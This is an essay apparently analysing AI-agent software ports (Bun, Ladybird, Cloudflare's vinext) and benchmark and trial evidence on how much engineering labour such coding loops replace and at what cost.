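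Tero Piirainen, who had moved his own projects to Bun, lists missed release dates, starting with July 7. He argues that the unsafe code undermines the reason for the port, and that the team should have put the same AI effort into writing disciplined Zig. The unsafe blocks do limit the benefit, but the Zig compiler didn't guarantee memory safety for any of the code. Sumner had also considered staying with Zig. The team had added Rust-style pointers to the Zig code, and had abandoned one memory leak fix because, without automatic release of memory, it couldn't be confident that the fix was correct. In a test that builds the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version uses 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB. But no one tried improving the Zig version with 64 agents and $165,000, so it's unclear whether changing languages was the better use of the money.

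### Ladybird's JavaScript engine

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a smaller port from February 2026, which a person controlled more closely. Andreas Kling, the founder of the independent web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and Codex to translate the first half of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads a script, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into bytecode, which is simple instructions for the rest of the engine. Kling chose what to port, in what order and in what style, and guided the work with hundreds of small prompts. He then had different models look for mistakes. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

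Kling required the two versions to produce identical trees and identical bytecode. This is a much stricter check than a test suite, because comparing the bytecode directly catches wrong instructions even when they don't affect the script's result. The new version also caused no failures in 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite or 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side, which tested them on every script in the pages he visited.

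This check suits parts of a program that turn a given text into one exact result. Much of Bun, however, deals with networks, files and processes whose timing varies, so two correct runs needn't match byte for byte. Because the check is so strict, the Rust code also has to reproduce details of the C++ code that serve no purpose in Rust, and Kling has put off cleaning up the Rust code until he can retire the old version.

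The two projects have since moved further apart in how much they leave to agents. In August, Sumner wrote that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". In a June statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Kling said that the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must be the ones who decide that they belong there, and must answer for the consequences.

### Cloudflare's version of Next.js

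Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, made by Vercel. In February 2026, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that competes with Vercel, had Claude write a replacement called vinext. It accepts the same website code as Next.js but works differently inside, so it is not a translation of the original program. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that this cost about $1,100 in tokens.

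| | Bun | Ladybird's engine | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Translation | Translation | New code with the same interface |
| Time | 11 days to the merge | About two weeks | Under a week |
| Token cost | About $165,000 | Not published | About $1,100 |
| Main check | Bun's full test suite | Identical output | Tests, some taken from Next.js |

After a few hours of planning, Faulkner gave Claude one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests, and was given any failures to fix until the tests passed. Other agents reviewed the pull requests and answered the reviews. Some changes were wrong because Claude had confidently written something that didn't match how Next.js behaves, and Faulkner regularly had to correct it. He gives four reasons why the project worked: Next.js has thorough documentation, it has thousands of tests, the existing build tool Vite already handled much of the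 difficult part, and the models had become good enough. Cloudflare had tried the same thing before and failed.

The first version covered 94% of Next.js's interface and passed over 2,000 tests, but it had serious security flaws. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, by Pedhapati and Jaiswal, reports that staff at the security company Hacktron confirmed 24 of the 45 findings from its AI auditor, some of them minor. Both companies had a commercial interest in reporting flaws, since Vercel competes with Cloudflare and Hacktron sells such audits, but Cloudflare did fix the problems.

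The worst flaw could give one visitor another visitor's login session if their requests arrived at about the same time. The tests sent one request at a time, so they never triggered it. Another flaw could show one user's private data to others. Next.js prevents this with a rule about which responses it may store and share. Pedhapati and Jaiswal did not find this rule in the Next.js documentation or tests, and think it came from past incidents. An agent working from the documentation and tests had no way to learn it.

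Vinext also repeated flaws that Next.js's developers had already fixed. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, told the research firm Forrester that the agents had made the same mistakes as the original programmers. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that the agents found and fixed these flaws as soon as the team pointed them to the public list of Next.js's past vulnerabilities. The list had been available from the start, but nobody had included it in the task.

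A new design can avoid the original program's flaws as well as repeat them. When Next.js's developers disclosed a new group of vulnerabilities in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) stated that none affected the latest version of vinext.

### What the old program supplies

An existing program settles most of the questions about what to build. Rajasekaran's planner had to invent features for its game maker, and the evaluator could only check the result against those features. Bun's agents didn't have to decide what `bun test` should do. The tests were also independent of the generator, because the developers had written them before the port and used them on a program with real users.

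The old program can also supply correct answers for inputs that no test covers. Bun's team used this again for a port of Microsoft's TypeScript checker. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that the port passed all 51,210 of the original's conformance tests. The team didn't consider that enough, so it deliberately misconfigured 72 public projects and required both checkers to report the same errors in the same places.

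The difference between Bun and vinext suggests that the source code matters as much as the tests. Code contains rules that people added after something went wrong and never wrote down anywhere else. A line-by-line translation preserves them even if no test covers them and the agent doesn't know why they are there. It also preserves old bugs, as with Bun's list of file names.

Having an old version to fall back on also makes mistakes less harmful. Ladybird kept its C++ code, and Bun's users could stay on the last Zig release while the team fixed the new one. A startup whose first release is faulty has no earlier version to return to.

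Some programmers think sceptics make too much of these advantages. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, says that calling the port simple because the agents had an oracle is "selling this entire thing short". He argues that AI can refine any complex program until it works if somebody builds a system to verify it. The port shows that current models can do an enormous amount of work against a good evaluator. But Sumner didn't have to build most of his evaluator, because Bun's developers had spent five years writing the program and its tests. A team with a new product would have to do that work itself, without knowing in advance which behaviour its users will depend on.

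## Measuring how much engineering work is replaced

Sumner's figures for Bun invite a simple argument, which people also apply to other loops:

1. A team of engineers would have needed N person-years to write the program.
2. A loop produced the same program.
3. The loop cost D dollars, far less than N years of salaries.
4. The loop therefore replaces N person-years of engineering.

The conclusion holds only if N is realistic, the program is equivalent, and D includes everything the loop needed. It also assumes that one success is typical of what a loop can do.

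### Who estimated the human time

For Bun and OpenAI's internal product, N is a guess by the people who built the program, and both teams work for companies that sell the models. Sumner mostly writes of "a small team" for Bun, but he once specifies three engineers who already know the codebase, working for about a year, so N is 3.

He has an interest in the result, but he also knows the work better than any outside critic, because he wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, before language models could help. His guess doesn't look inflated, since three engineers would each have to translate and debug about 780 lines per working day to port Bun's Zig code in a year. Kling managed roughly 2,000 lines a day on a simpler port, but agents wrote the code for him.

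Estimates of human time for large tasks are very uncertain, even when they come from people with no product to promote. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, so the estimated saving varies by a factor of 8.5. Expressing that saving in money would also require assuming a salary.

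*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a reason to doubt the longest estimates. Its author used language models to estimate how long people would need for a set of machine-learning tasks, then compared the estimates with his own predictions for three of the tasks. Adjusting the estimates to match his predictions made the tasks that AI models could apparently handle three to eight times shorter. He thinks the models overestimate the time needed for jobs of weeks or months because a person with that much time can find a shortcut, such as labelling the data by hand. A team facing a year of translation might likewise have found a quicker way to remove Bun's memory bugs.

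### Whether the product is the same

Bun satisfies the second premise better than the other large projects because the port passed the original's tests and its users could compare the two versions. Carlini's compiler builds many of the programs that GCC builds, but produces slower code and accepts invalid programs. A fair N for it is the time people would need to write a compiler of that quality, which is far less than the decades of work in GCC.

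A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that customers need a program that does the job, not an exact equivalent. Someone then has to define what the program must do, and passing the tests is often too weak a definition.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that had passed its tests. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the tests for their tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

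METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% to correct for noise in the maintainers' decisions, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

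The agents had only one attempt and never saw the maintainers' objections, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. A loop lets agents revise, but more rounds with the same tests would not have helped, because these changes had already passed them. The evaluator would need to find the problems a maintainer would object to.

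The five models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Code quality was already improving, and that improvement accounted for most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The human fixes also changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study doesn't show how maintainers would judge a whole program.

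### Who wrote the specification and the tests

The $165,000 for Bun leaves out the cost of its existing test suite. That is fair for the port, because three engineers translating by hand would have used the same tests, but applying the ratio to a new product would be misleading.

Whole-program benchmarks vary in how much of the specification and how many tests they give the agent, and *MirrorCode* gives it a great deal. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets the documentation and sample tests, can run the original program on any input, and can score its own code on the visible tests as often as it likes. This makes each attempt a generator-evaluator loop with an oracle. Hidden tests, about a third of the total, help decide whether the program passes, and every output must match exactly. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, the best model in the original results, scored 56%, though every model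 failed the most complex tasks.

*ProgramBench*, a Meta benchmark from May 2026, asks agents to rebuild a program given only the program and its documentation. None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. The lack of sample tests may explain part of the difference, but the benchmark also includes very large programs such as FFmpeg and SQLite, and models have improved a great deal since May.

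Agents do even worse when they have to work out the requirements by using a product. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) tested five frontier systems by having them explore 54 real websites and Android apps through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and then rebuild them. The best system fully reproduced 22.9% of the hidden requirements. The agents never found some features and built others badly.

Results are much higher on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), where agents build web applications from scratch. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%, at $22.13 and about 41 minutes per application. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.48% at $3.23 per application. The two benchmarks use different applications and scoring, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the specification. But a team that knows exactly what it wants can expect more from an agent than a team that gives it an old product and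 asks for a similar one.

Agents can also write specifications, as Rajasekaran's planner did, but a planner for an existing business would have to find out what the business's customers rely on. It could easily fail to do so, as the security rule missing from vinext shows.

### What maintenance follows

A program that took 11 days to write can still be hard to change. Developers call the extra work this creates later technical debt, and some researchers now measure it by having agents work on code that other agents have changed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compares how well later agents do on such code. Most of the harm came from tests that an earlier change had broken. Later agents almost never fixed these failures, which accumulated from one task to the next.

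When an agent's code still passed the earlier tests, the researchers couldn't detect that it made the next task any harder. This is encouraging for loops, because a harness can reject any change that breaks an old test, but it is less reassuring for behaviour that no test covers. The researchers also looked for features of the code other than its test results that would predict when it would hinder the next task, and found none. A team therefore can't rely on a quick inspection to tell which code will cause trouble.

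*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures how agents' code gets wordier and less orderly as they extend it. It cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% over 98 consecutive milestones, each building on the agents' earlier code. Later milestones may have been harder, so bad code may not explain the whole drop.

Code written by people needs maintenance too, so a fair comparison would subtract the work of maintaining a human-written version. Bun may well take less work to maintain in Rust, but a port by hand would have brought the same benefit.

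### Failures nobody published

Companies rarely announce that they spent $165,000 on a loop that produced nothing useful. Write-ups of successful projects do include some failures, such as Cloudflare's earlier attempt to replace Next.js. But nobody knows how many other teams tried something similar and didn't publish the result, so a success rate can't be calculated from the published projects.

Benchmarks count every run, including unsuccessful ones. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a requirements document, an interface description and an empty folder, and asked for a complete repository. A run succeeded only if it passed every hidden test. Of 172 unsuccessful runs, 51 never received a complete result, and 95 of the other 121 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests.

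Whether such a near miss counts as a failure depends on who receives the program. An engineer who can find and repair the last few faults may save weeks of work, but a customer who has no engineer is left with a program that doesn't work properly, and may not be able to tell that it's faulty.

A failure also costs less if the team notices it early. Sumner could have stopped after his three-file trial, having spent only a tiny part of the final bill. Someone planning a similar project should still budget for failed attempts, which Sumner's bill doesn't include because his attempt succeeded.

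### The Bun port in dollars

Bun hasn't published its salaries, so suppose an engineer costs between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and equipment. Three person-years would then cost between $600,000 and $1.5 million.

Let $N$ be the person-years that the hand port would need, $S$ the yearly cost of an engineer, $T$ the token bill and $h$ the person-years that people still spent on the AI port. The hand port costs this many times as much as the AI port:

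$$\text{ratio} = \frac{N S}{T + h S}$$

Sumner's 11 days of supervision are about a twentieth of a working year. The later repairs are harder to count. If two engineers had worked only on the port during the 14 weeks between the merge and the stable release, they would have spent about half a person-year. The real figure could be higher or lower, and the team also used more tokens in that time. Each row below includes Sumner's 11 days except the first:

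| Assumptions | Ratio at $200,000 per engineer | Ratio at $500,000 per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the merge and nothing else | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Sumner's 11 days added | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Half a person-year of later repairs | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| A whole person-year of later repairs | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Half a person-year of repairs and twice the tokens | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Half a person-year of repairs, and the hand port takes 1.5 person-years | 1.1 | 1.7 |
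| Half a person-year of repairs, and the hand port takes 6 person-years | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| No repairs, but two failed attempts for every success | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The AI port is cheaper in every row, though sometimes only slightly. It would be the more expensive option at the lower salary if Lockwood's poorly supported guess of nearly $800,000 were right.

The rows with repairs may be too harsh on the AI port, because engineers porting by hand would also have introduced bugs. If Sumner's year covers only the work up to the merge, and each port then needs half a person-year of repairs, the ratio is between 2.5 and 4.0. Higher salaries always favour the AI port here, but by less when it needs a lot of human work, because they then raise the cost of both ports.

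The labour saved varies less than the ratio of human work between the two ports. If only Sumner's 11 days are counted for the AI port, the hand port needs about 60 times as much human work. Adding a person-year of repairs to the AI port cuts the ratio to about three, but the saving falls only from 2.95 person-years to 1.95. If Sumner's estimate is right, "two or three person-years" is therefore a safer description of the saving than any multiple.

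The calendar time saved also depends on which milestone counts as finishing. A year is 33 times as long as the 11 days to the merge, but only a little over three times as long as the wait for the first stable release.

Bun's team would never have done the port by hand. Sumner writes that a year without new features or bug fixes was out of the question, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. The loop therefore didn't replace work that three engineers would otherwise have done. The team's unwillingness to do the port by hand implies that it was worth less to them than three person-years and a year's delay to everything else, though it could still have been worth many times $165,000.

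In a survey from May, METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value, because AI makes some jobs so quick that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Comparing the time those jobs take with and without AI gives a large speedup, even if the results matter little. The speedup can also understate the gain in value when AI makes a more valuable project possible. Sumner would presumably count Bun as such a project.

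### Trials of developer speed

METR has also timed developers instead of asking them how long a job would have taken. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result surprised many people, but the tools used in the trial are long out of date.

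METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.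 Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

If the 18% were right, five engineers with AI could do the work of about six without it. That is far less than the tenfold saving OpenAI's team estimated for its internal product, but the trial covered developers using late-2025 tools on existing projects, and the tasks missing from it were probably the ones where AI would have saved the most time. METR's trials give good reason to check people's impressions of their own speed, but they are poor evidence of how an unattended loop with a current model would perform.

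### The pace of research at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure the output of a whole company. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. It is doubtful that they are as concise, since agents can easily write more lines than a job needs. The estimate is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

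METR examined the company's progress more directly between August and October 2026. Its staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index of benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

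The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

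A doubled pace is hard to convert into a number of engineers replaced. Research teams rarely double their progress by doubling their staff, because some work has to happen in sequence and more people need more coordination. Matching the AI's contribution with people alone might therefore take far more than twice the staff, or be impossible. The assessment also covers every use of AI at the company, from writing code to analysing experiments, so it doesn't show how much loops with a separate evaluator contributed.

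METR measured the result of the work rather than the volume of code, which supports the person-year argument. If agents were mostly producing code that someone later had to throw away, Anthropic's models would be unlikely to improve faster. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the same gain may not appear in work that is harder to score.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have given the same large task to a loop, a single agent and human engineers. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison. Rajasekaran compared one run of a loop with one run of a single agent, without a human team. METR's trials compared developers with and without AI tools. *MirrorCode* measures what agents do but only estimates how long people would take.

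*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison with human developers. Agents redo changes from a project's history, and the researchers compare the result with what the developers wrote. The researchers expect signs of technical debt to grow faster from one release to the next in the agents' version, and they test whether this happens. Both versions follow the same sequence of changes, so a difference between them can't be explained by later tasks being harder. The study compares agents with people, so it doesn't show what a separate evaluator adds.

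The cost of the human group is probably the main obstacle to a full comparison. Paying three engineers to each rebuild gotree without AI would cost between about $23,000 and $490,000, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 weeks and the salaries assumed for Bun. Three runs by Opus 4.7 would cost about $750. METR is considering trials in which developers do a fixed task with or without AI. Adding a third group, in which a loop does the task alone, would cost little more and would replace the guess about N with a measurement for at least one program.
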